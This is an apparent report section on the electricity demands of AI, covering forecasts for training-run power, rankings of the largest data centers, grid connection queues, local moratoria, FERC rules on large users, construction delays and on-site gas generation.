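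In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave the same range of 4–16 GW for the largest run. The range probably comes from the Epoch AI and EPRI forecast, so it adds little independent evidence about demand. Bengio and colleagues also judged that energy probably won't stop compute from scaling before the end of the decade, a question the earlier forecast left open. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, which is near the middle of the range.

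If the historical trend has held, the largest training run of 2026 used around 330 MW. The largest data centers can already supply several times that, so the power available at a single site probably isn't limiting the size of runs yet.

### The largest site

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026 with 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), follows with 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene has 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's 10% lead is well within the margin of error.

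The order also depends on the measure. Colossus 2 is first in facility power, with about 1.32 GW compared with about 1.24 GW at New Carlisle. Epoch AI calculates these figures by multiplying IT power, by default, by 1.2 at sites run by companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 elsewhere. Colossus 2 is also first in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and will grow to 1.5 GW of IT power in early 2027.

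Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At these rates, power grows 2.3-fold and compute 3.3-fold each year, so compute per watt at the record sites has risen by about 43% a year. This independently supports the 40% used in the forecasts.

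Sites already under construction won't keep up this pace. Another 18 months of doubling every ten months would bring the record to about 3.6 GW in spring 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT power. A larger one could still appear, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and the fastest sites take less than two years to build. But its developer would have to start almost immediately.

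Fairwater would be big enough for the 1–2 GW training run that EPRI expects in 2028, but far smaller than the 5 GW data center that Anthropic expected to need that year. By 2030, even a run at the low end of the 4–16 GW range would need a much larger site than any on Epoch AI's list of the largest planned data centers, unless developers spread it over several sites.

### The total fleet

AI companies need much more power than their largest training runs use. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI's electricity was split about equally among training, experiments and inference. Because of this split, and because several companies compete at the frontier, Epoch AI and EPRI thought that total AI capacity could exceed 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with more than 50 GW in the United States.

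By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold enough AI chips to use about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI. That is close to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by their maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. The total is the power needed to run every chip at full load at once, so actual use is lower. It also includes chips that have been sold but not yet plugged in.

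In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 120 GW of capacity across all data centers worldwide and expects another 120 GW by 2030, three quarters of it for AI, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency also tracks 93 large sites built for AI. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and will reach about 50 GW when they are complete.

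| Quantity | Latest estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 0.15 GW (2025) | 4–16 GW by 2030 |
| Largest site, IT power | 1.0 GW (November 2026) | 2.3 GW in 2028 |
| AI data centers in the United States | 5 GW (August 2025) | 50–100 GW by 2030 |
| All AI chips worldwide at full load | 30 GW (end of 2025) | Over 100 GW by 2030 |
| All data centers worldwide, capacity | 120 GW (2026) | 240 GW by 2030 |
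| All data centers worldwide, average use | 55 GW (2025) | 114 GW by 2030 |

### Why the totals differ

Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from comparing capacity with use. Data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report. That is an average of 55 GW, less than half of the 120 GW of capacity. Operators often secure a larger grid connection than they need at first, then fill the building with servers gradually.

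The same expansion can therefore look very different depending on whether a headline reports energy use or capacity. The IEA expects AI data centers to use an additional 350 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent*. That is an average of 40 GW, but the data centers using it have about 90 GW of capacity. Utilities have to plan for something close to 90 GW because they must be able to serve a site at its peak.

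Definitions of AI capacity also vary. The IEA's 17 GW leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centers, while Epoch AI's 30 GW includes every chip from the five largest manufacturers. In its earlier report, the IEA expected electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. For a tripling to add 350 terawatt-hours, use in 2025 must be about 175 terawatt-hours, or 20 GW on average. That average is compatible with Epoch AI's 30 GW at full load.

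Different starting points may also explain why Epoch AI's figure for the United States in 2030 rose from about 50 GW in August 2025 to 100 GW in July 2026. Ostrovsky says only that demand could reach 100 GW if the trend continues. The older forecast started from 5 GW in the United States and assumed the country had half the world's AI capacity, which implies 10 GW worldwide. But chips sold by the end of 2025 needed 30 GW. AI capacity can't have tripled in about four months, so the 5 GW was probably too low or left out chips that companies had bought but not yet installed.

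If half of the 30 GW was in the United States, the country had 15 GW at the end of 2025. Growing from 15 GW to 100 GW in five years would take 46% growth a year, less than the 58% needed to go from 5 GW to 50 GW in the same time. So the forecast could double from 50 GW to 100 GW without forecasters expecting faster growth. If American AI capacity doubled every year from 15 GW, it would pass 100 GW before the end of 2028.

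The IEA's forecast for 2030 is more cautious because it allows for shortages. Besides limited grid connections, the agency expects advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment to stay scarce for years, which it says lowers its forecast, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Adding its 90 GW of new AI capacity to Epoch AI's 30 GW gives roughly 120 GW worldwide in 2030. If the United States keeps half of the world's capacity, Ostrovsky's 100 GW implies 200 GW worldwide. Growing from 120 GW to 200 GW at 46% a year takes about 16 months, so on these rough numbers the IEA's forecast would be that far behind the trend, partly because of chip shortages.

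### Extending the trend to 2035

Horton starts from the older forecast, in which American AI data centers grow tenfold between 2025 and 2030, from 5 GW to 50 GW. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW by 2035. Her comparison of that figure with all the electricity American customers now buy assumes the data centers run close to full capacity. If they used half their capacity, as data centers generally do, they would average 250 GW, about half of what American power plants produced in 2023. Even so, the country would have to build power plants at a pace it hasn't attempted in decades.

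Growth of 38% a year would take capacity from Ostrovsky's 100 GW in 2030 to 500 GW by 2035. Another tenfold increase from 100 GW would mean 1,000 GW, not far below the 1,200 GW capacity of all American power plants today. Nobody is forecasting that, but it shows how much a ten-year extrapolation depends on its starting point.

The 500 GW projection also depends on investment. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that price, going from 100 GW to 500 GW would cost about $11 trillion, or $2.2 trillion a year, excluding replacements for worn-out or outdated chips. That annual cost is more than double the nearly $1 trillion that companies are spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Investors would fund it only if AI were earning enormous revenue by then and larger models and more inference were still worth their cost. EPRI expects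 that a single training cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and regards the return on such spending as a key uncertainty.

Another assumption is that chips will keep improving at about the current rate. Faster improvement would let companies do the same work with less power. A further assumption is that the United States will keep its share of the world's AI data centers, although a shortage of American power would itself push companies to build elsewhere.

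Horton doesn't predict that the United States will reach 500 GW. She thinks companies could start investing now in the energy infrastructure this would need, the country could decide to slow down, perhaps as part of a global agreement, or growth could slow without anyone choosing it. The IEA, by contrast, sees a chance that demand will exceed its forecast after 2030, because investment in factories that make chips and power equipment will have relieved some of today's shortages.

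Even with 500 GW in 2035, compute would grow more slowly than it does today. With power growing by 38% a year and chip efficiency by 40%, American AI compute would roughly double each year, whereas the world's stock tripled in 2025. If power stopped growing, companies could still raise compute by up to 40% a year by replacing old chips with new ones. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years.

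## What holds up new data centers: grid connections, equipment, land or permits?

Getting electricity is the slowest step at most sites that depend on new power plants or transmission lines. A large data center takes one to three years to build, while the median new American power plant was waiting 55 months to connect to the grid in 2023. Slow permits and shortages of equipment and workers tend to add months, but local opposition, which spread quickly in 2026, has stopped some projects.

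### From an empty site to a working data center

A developer needs land, permits, power, a building and chips. It can pursue most of these at once, and the data center opens when the last one is in place.

Stargate Abilene shows how the steps overlap. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of construction to the second quarter of 2024. According to SynMax, a company that monitors construction by satellite and drone, the first two of eight buildings came online at the end of July 2025, or two months later by the developer's own account. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) records that in March 2026 the site had 421 MW of IT power and the last four buildings had roofs. By November it had 824 MW, and nearly the whole campus was running. The first buildings took a little over a year, and the whole campus took about two and a half.

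Crusoe, the developer, could run the first buildings while crews worked on the others. Epoch AI assumes that installing the racks and network takes about 150 days once a building has a roof, and longer if satellite images show no cooling or power equipment.

| Step | Typical time | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Study of a large user's request for grid power | 2–3 months (federal target) to a year (Musk's account) | Design and permits |
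| Transformer delivery | Almost a year | Construction |
| Ordinary data center | 12–18 months | Work on the grid connection |
| Campus of over 1 GW | 2–3 years | Early buildings run while later ones go up |
| New power plant's grid connection | 55 months | All of the above |

Build times vary widely between projects. xAI opened its first Colossus data center in 122 days by using a former factory, while Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will take four to five years. TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* reports that Crusoe has filed plans for two more buildings in Jayton, Texas, with work to start in January 2027 and the first building to open 28 months later.

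At the Abilene campus, getting enough grid power took longer than constructing the buildings. According to Saxena's *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (2026), Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant on the site to make up for limited utility power and was still waiting for more grid capacity in September 2026. Without the plant, the campus would probably have had finished buildings it couldn't fully use.

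### One queue for power plants, another for data centers

Before a power plant may connect, the grid operator simulates the network with the plant added to find out whether any line or transformer would be overloaded and which upgrades would prevent that. By Gillett's figures, the median plant's wait grew from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

The main reason is that operators study requests in the order they arrive, and each result depends on the requests ahead of it. Suppose a line has room for another 500 MW. A 400 MW wind farm applies first and a 300 MW gas plant second. Only 100 MW remains for the gas plant, so the operator tells its developer to pay for a new line. If the wind farm then drops out, the gas plant no longer needs the new line, and the operator has to redo the study.

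Such withdrawals are common because applying costs far less than building. Developers file requests for projects they may never build, to hold a place or to find out what a connection would cost. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* summarizes an article by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who write that the renewable plants waiting to connect exceed all the country's existing generation.

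A data center applies for grid service as a customer, usually to the local utility, so it doesn't join this queue or face the 55-month median unless it brings its own power plant to the grid. The generator queue still matters, because every large new user needs electricity from somewhere. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, expects to fall short in summer 2028. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

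The queue for large users also contains speculative requests. A developer can ask several utilities to serve one data center and then build at only one location. The research firm Cleanview counted 98.6 GW of planned data centers in Texas, where 7 GW now operate (cited in Getlen, 2026, *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*). If all of these were built, Texas alone would have about as much capacity as Ostrovsky expects AI to need nationwide by 2030. Virginia has plans for another 36 GW. Companies almost certainly won't build all of this on schedule, but utilities have to work out which requests are real before they know what to build.

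### Transmission lines and equipment

Even where power plants have spare capacity, transmission lines may not be able to deliver the extra power. When a line is full, the grid operator has to run a more expensive plant closer to the customers. Gillett reports that this and other inefficiencies cost American grids $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

Building new transmission lines is the slowest remedy, taking over ten years on average according to Anthropic. A line may cross hundreds of properties and several states, and any owner or state can delay it, whereas a data center needs approval in only one place. A developer who wants to open in 2028 therefore has to choose a location where existing lines have spare capacity or new ones are well under way.

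Most equipment arrives sooner. Transformers lower the voltage of incoming power to a level the buildings can use, and switchgear contains the breakers that shut off a circuit when something goes wrong. Both are in short supply. The consulting firm McKinsey puts the wait for transformers and similar equipment at almost a year, according to The Business Times' *Google, Blackstone cloud venture faces delays at data centre sites*. Most data centers take longer than that to build, so a developer who orders before breaking ground needn't open late. The shortage hurts developers who order late or take over another developer's site. Google and Blackstone's new cloud venture, known as Project Braid, found one site unsuitable because it lacked the right transformers.

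Gas turbines are harder to get because, according to Musk, manufacturers have sold out through 2030. The shortage delays both data centers that make their own power and new gas plants that would supply the grid. Even before this shortage, large American power plants took two to six years to build, as Epoch AI noted in 2025.

### Land and workers

Data centers don't need much land for the power they use. The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, covers 1,200 acres and will draw about 2 GW, or 600 acres per gigawatt. Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, needs about 570 acres per gigawatt. Other sites are much more compact. A 1.4 GW campus in Childress, Texas, covers 270 acres, and the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, will fit the same capacity onto 250 (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). The first two sites may need more land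 partly because they generate their own electricity from gas. Even at 600 acres per gigawatt, 100 GW of data centers would fit into a square less than ten miles on a side.

Suitable sites are much scarcer than land. A developer needs power, fiber-optic cable, water and workers in the same place, along with the money to build. Many developers promise all of these but turn out to lack one, which SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* identifies as the main cause of delays. Some places have plenty of land and gas but no pipeline to bring the gas to the site. Others have a strong grid connection left over from a closed factory, but neighbors object to a data center there.

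High wages can draw workers to a site, but housing them can be difficult. Molinari (2026) found in *La febbre per il data center più grande del mondo* that electricians and welders were earning record wages in Abilene, while rents soared and workers crowded into motels and campers. A truck driver delivering electrical parts was told he would have to unload them himself because the site was short of staff. He is suing two of the contractors after a worker on a ladder dropped a chain on his head.

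*Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that building 100 GW would take 417,000 workers, scaling up from Abilene's 5,000. This assumes that companies build all of it at the same time. If they spread the work evenly over five years and each site took as long as Abilene, about half would be under construction at any moment, requiring roughly 200,000 workers. Other sites may also need fewer workers than Abilene. The announced figure for the larger Michigan project is only about 700 union tradespeople, although that may leave out some crews. Still, 200,000 would be a heavy demand on a country with 800,000 electricians, since electrical work is a large part of building a data center.

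### Permits and local opposition

A project needs permits for its land use, its emissions and often its water. Each permit gives opponents a chance to stop the project. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth over $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That was as much disruption as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months.

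Governments have responded with moratoria, or temporary bans on new projects. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have done so since February. On July 14 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium, which suspends state environmental permits for the largest data centers for up to a year. Oregon's governor later asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, and a state senator in Virginia has proposed a three-year moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

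New York has only 205 MW of data centers, so its pause matters less than what happens in Texas and Virginia. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has ordered a freeze on new projects while the state studies how developers pay for electricity. The Business Times reports that the freeze disrupted some of Project Braid's plans. A long freeze in Texas could slow the national buildout.

Some data center moratoria are weaker than they look. Developers have challenged them in court, and several local governments have already withdrawn or replaced theirs (Mondaq, *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). Memphis, where SpaceXAI built Colossus 2, considered a one-year moratorium but chose a shorter pause (Building Design+Construction, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

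A ban in one county may just move the project to another. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes two Republican legislators in North Carolina who argue that data centers refused there will go to Virginia or overseas. If they are right, moratoria do little to reduce total compute. But relocating takes time, because the developer has to restart permits and grid studies, and it gets harder as more places refuse. Opposition has also spread beyond the United States. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Google recently halted work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.

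### Who pays for the grid

Much of the opposition to data centers concerns electricity bills. Data centers can raise bills by competing with other customers for the output of existing power plants, which pushes up prices. They can also raise bills because utilities have to build lines and substations to serve them, and regulators usually spread the cost of the network over all customers. If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, other customers may have to pay for it.

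In a study requested by Virginia's legislature, its auditors estimated that the state's electricity demand would double within ten years if nothing held it back, mainly because of data centers. Getlen reports that building enough to meet even half of that growth would be very difficult, and that the growth would probably raise costs for all customers. But the auditors also credited the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of the state's annual output. A large new customer can lower other people's bills if it pays more towards the network than it costs to serve, so its effect on bills depends largely on the terms of its contract.

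Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the stricter terms that grid operators are now writing for large users. New England's grid operator would charge them the full cost of their upgrades, plus a fee if they leave early. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, would share the cost of each connection's upgrades among its customers, but only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit applies to any user of 50 MW or more, so a 1 GW data center that needed $300 million of upgrades would pay $275 million itself.

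These rules make projects more expensive but could speed up the serious ones. A developer who must pay a large deposit is less likely to file five requests for one data center, so the grid operator has fewer studies to do.

### Federal action on large users

States have traditionally overseen how large customers connect, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and the connection of power plants. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider rules for customers that use more than 20 MW. FERC asked for comments on whether it could guarantee a study within 60 days to customers that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

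FERC then started with individual regions, setting out in December 2025 how data centers built next to power plants may connect in PJM (Blank Rome, *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*). In January 2026 it approved a new process for large users in SPP. On June 18 it ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for users of 50 MW or more, or to propose better ones. According to Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, FERC wants studies within 60 to 90 days, deposits that rise as a project advances, and joint studies of data centers and the power plants that will serve them.

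The six operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's demand. They don't include ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's authority, so the orders will do little for the data centers planned in Texas.

FERC has also blocked most of PJM's plan for large new power users. PJM expects to run short of power from 2027 and wanted to cut these users off first in an emergency unless they had brought matching generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC made the decision in October 2026 because the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM did keep a registry of large users, which should help it plan. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that FERC commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions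 should lose power before ordinary customers, but said that state regulators should make that rule.

In November the grid operators filed their proposals. PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single 12-month cycle, which it says should take half as long as the current process. But it doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027, so the first studies would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, and any grid upgrades would come after that. Wilson and Li expect the June orders to shorten the queues eventually but to have little immediate effect. Makholm and Olive doubt that the orders will work at all, partly because they don't consider the grid operators impartial.

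### How much capacity is late

In February 2026 the data company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data centers due that year could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). About 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. Since a data center usually takes at least 12 months to build, very little of it could have opened on time. SynMax's satellite data suggested that about 40% of American sites due in 2026 would be more than three months late, though the companies denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

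Delays on this scale reduce total compute only modestly. Suppose that compute would otherwise triple each year, as it did in 2025, and that 40% of new capacity always arrives three months late. The world would then have about 10% less compute, which would put it roughly one month behind. Six-month delays would put it about two months behind.

Delays also seem to be getting longer, which would slow growth as well. The people running Project Braid now give a data center a 50% chance of opening on time, down from 90% three years ago, according to anonymous sources cited by The Business Times. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reports that half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, but many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 hadn't done so by June 2026. SynMax sells its data to investors who want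 early warning of delays, so it benefits when people worry about them, but it also found several projects running ahead of public expectations.

The share of projects running late can also rise because developers plan worse. First-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline, The Week reports, and some of them announced dates they had little chance of meeting. When such a project slips, the world loses less compute than the announcement implies.

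A regulatory data firm counted at least 47 large American data center projects that had stalled, been withdrawn or failed to win approval by mid-October. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) lists financing trouble as a cause alongside power and permits. For example, Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't fund a data center in West Virginia or deliver it on time.

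OpenAI's Stargate sites give a more detailed picture. The table combines Epoch AI's April 2026 survey with later news.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Gas and grid | Nearly all running in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | On-site gas | First building due in late 2026 |
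| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | On-site gas | Gas pipeline six months late |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | On-site | First building due in October 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Grid | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Grid | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Probably grid | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

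Abilene is the only Stargate site old enough to judge, and it has roughly kept to Epoch AI's schedule. In April, Epoch AI expected five of the other sites, totaling 8.1 GW, to finish in the last quarter of 2028, so the final deadline for most of Stargate is still two years away. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene by 0.9 GW, but Microsoft took over a neighboring site of the same size, so the compute is still expected, but for Microsoft.

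Permit problems can threaten a large project, as with Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will make its power in fuel cells that run on natural gas. The state land office denied permits for the pipeline, which had to be rerouted and was delayed about six months, to February 2027. The fuel cells also needed an air-quality permit, which the state was due to decide on by November 23, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ enerji duvarına çarptı*. In September Oracle, which will own the chips, sent the developer a force majeure notice. The notice would let Oracle delay payments if events outside its control make the site miss its 2028 date, as ABC Money reported in *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026).

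Oracle says the project remains on schedule, and in September Epoch AI still projected a large amount of compute there by the end of 2028. If the pipeline arrives in early 2027, there will still be time to finish by then. But the developer has already borrowed $18 billion, and at 5% interest, each six months of delay would cost $450 million.

OpenAI's plans are still growing. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The campus would be larger than all seven Stargate sites combined.

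### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argues that compute growth could slow even if every project finished on time, because bigger projects take longer. In 2025 it estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it. A company that wants a few hundred chips can rent them within days. Tens of thousands take about six months to buy. Hundreds of thousands may need a new data center, which takes one to two years to build, and a million or more need a very large one, which takes two to three years. Beyond that, the industry would need new chip factories.

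Longer lead times slow growth if investors want to see the returns on one expansion before they pay for the next. For example, a company that grows tenfold with each expansion, and finishes one before starting the next, would grow a thousandfold in six years if each took two years. If the expansions took two, three and four years, the same growth would take nine years, and the annual rate would fall from 3.2-fold during the first expansion to 1.8-fold during the last.

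Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI thought each tenfold increase might add as little as four months to lead times. Companies can also shorten lead times, for example by applying for permits before they have raised the money.

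So far, investors haven't waited for one data center to be finished before funding the next. OpenAI's partners broke ground on six more Stargate sites before they had finished Abilene. In mid-2025 Goldman Sachs expected the largest cloud companies to invest $1.15 trillion from 2025 through 2027. A year later, according to Getlen, it expected them to invest up to $1.1 trillion in 2027 alone. Because companies are building several generations of data centers at once, a longer wait for each one needn't slow construction overall. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed since 2023, as we would expect from Epoch AI's argument, but chip shortages or the size of the market could explain the slowdown equally well.

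Companies can build ahead of returns only if investors accept the risk, and the amounts at stake are rising. A company can start a second $40 billion campus before it knows whether the first will be profitable, but doing the same with a trillion-dollar cluster would be much harder. Epoch AI's argument may well apply to the largest projects of the 2030s, even though it has not applied to those of 2026.

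## Can AI companies get power without waiting for the grid?

AI companies can already get power without waiting for the grid, mostly by burning natural gas beside the data center. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect about 3 GW of American IT capacity to run on its own power plants by the end of 2026. They also count firm orders for 75 GW of generating equipment for AI. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of data to the industry. How much of the 75 GW arrives on time depends on factories, air permits and gas pipelines as well as money.

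### Why companies pay more for earlier power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI chip. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel estimated that owning and running an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, and that doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. A rough calculation gives the same difference. With its share of the servers and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, which at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about 10 cents an hour, or 7% of the total.

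If power arrives a year late and the chip sits idle, its owner still bears most of the other $1.30 an hour, or about $11,400 over the year. Paying double for electricity over the chip's five-year life would add only $4,400. The more expensive power is worth buying if it arrives at least five months sooner.

A company that hasn't bought its chips yet loses less by waiting for power, because it forgoes only the profit. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the profit is 60 cents an hour, or about $5,300 a year, so power at twice the price would have to arrive ten months sooner to be worth buying. Rents have risen since, which shortens that time.

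Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) applies this reasoning to the whole industry. It estimates that chips cost about ten times as much as power in the newest data centers, so they would still cost about three times as much if the price of power tripled. It expects power shortages to delay construction by months, not years. It also argues that America's flat electricity output doesn't show that the country can't build more. Prices barely rose faster than inflation for 20 years, which suggests that Americans didn't want much more power. This is a good argument about power plants, but a weaker one about transmission lines, some of which need approval from 1,700 landowners.

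More recent estimates make early power look even more valuable. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid power plant for 1 GW of IT capacity at about $5 billion. They calculate that selling access to the best models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. But few companies earn close to that. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that a company renting out chips earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. The plant would cost such a company about half a year's revenue, which is still a reasonable price for opening a year or two earlier.

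These figures show that companies will pay for faster power, but not that anyone can supply it.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

xAI showed how fast on-site power could be. In 2024 it installed 100,000 GPUs at Colossus in Memphis in 122 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need 140 MW. xAI didn't wait for the grid to supply this, or for manufacturers to make new generators. It rented gas turbines and engines mounted on trucks. It moved almost as fast on Colossus 2, where SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted about 200 MW of cooling equipment within six months of xAI buying the site. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to get that far.

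Most companies can't copy xAI exactly, because rental fleets are limited. They have to order new equipment, and the options differ in cost and speed. The table mostly uses Pandey and colleagues' figures from late 2025, when prices were rising.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | About $1,500 | 4–6 years from planning | Slow to build |
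| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Full order books |
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | Full order books |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Hundreds of units to maintain |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install once delivered | Cost, and stacks that last 5–6 years |

OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity, close to Musk's figure of 1.7 GW of generators per gigawatt. Some companies save money on spare generators by accepting more interruptions. According to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its AI data centers, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year.

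Musk objected that turbine makers can't expand because so few companies cast the blades and vanes. Pandey and colleagues largely agree. They count four such companies in the West, one more than Musk, and note that these companies also supply jet engine makers. The casting companies are much smaller than their customers and would suffer most if AI demand collapsed after they expanded, so even a promise of strong demand might not persuade them to expand.

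Large turbines alone couldn't power 100 GW of AI in the United States unless AI companies outbid most other buyers. In December 2025, Epoch AI added up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens and got more than 200 GW of turbines through 2030. The big turbine makers earn only 20–40% of their revenue in the United States, and if they sold the same share of their turbines there, the country would get 40–80 GW of those 200. Grid planners would count on about 80% of that at peak demand, which leaves 32–64 GW for all American users combined.

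Developers have instead turned to other machines, and by September 2026 they were ordering more and more piston engines. These run at lower temperatures, so most of their parts can be made of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. The number of manufacturers with large on-site orders from data centers rose from 12 to 22 in about nine months. One of them, INNIO, plans to increase its annual output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

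When Dwarkesh Patel raised Musk's point about blades, Dylan Patel replied, "Just be inefficient. It's fine." He thinks AI companies can afford up to $3,500 per kilowatt, more than twice the cost of a combined-cycle plant. On this evidence, the blade shortage delays the cheapest kind of gas plant but doesn't prevent on-site power.

The resale market for turbines also suggests that the shortage is less severe than the order books imply. Holbrook and colleagues found a delivery slot that resold for 16% above the original price, or 46% including all costs, even though buyers could have afforded to pay double. This is only one sale, though, and some slots belong to speculators who have no data center to power.

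Orders for on-site generators still far exceed the capacity in operation. At Shackelford's ratio, 75 GW of generators would support about 46 GW of IT capacity. On-site power would have to double every year from 3 GW to reach that by the end of 2030. Holbrook and colleagues expect several years of growth that fast, but building so many private power plants at once will be difficult. Chips in a training run speed up and slow down together, so demand at the first Colossus jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, and xAI had to add 150 MW of batteries to smooth them.

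### Air permits and gas supply

Gas plants emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally faces a full review, which can delay it by years. Even with good pollution controls, a gas plant reaches that limit at about 260 MW. A 1 GW plant would emit almost four times that much.

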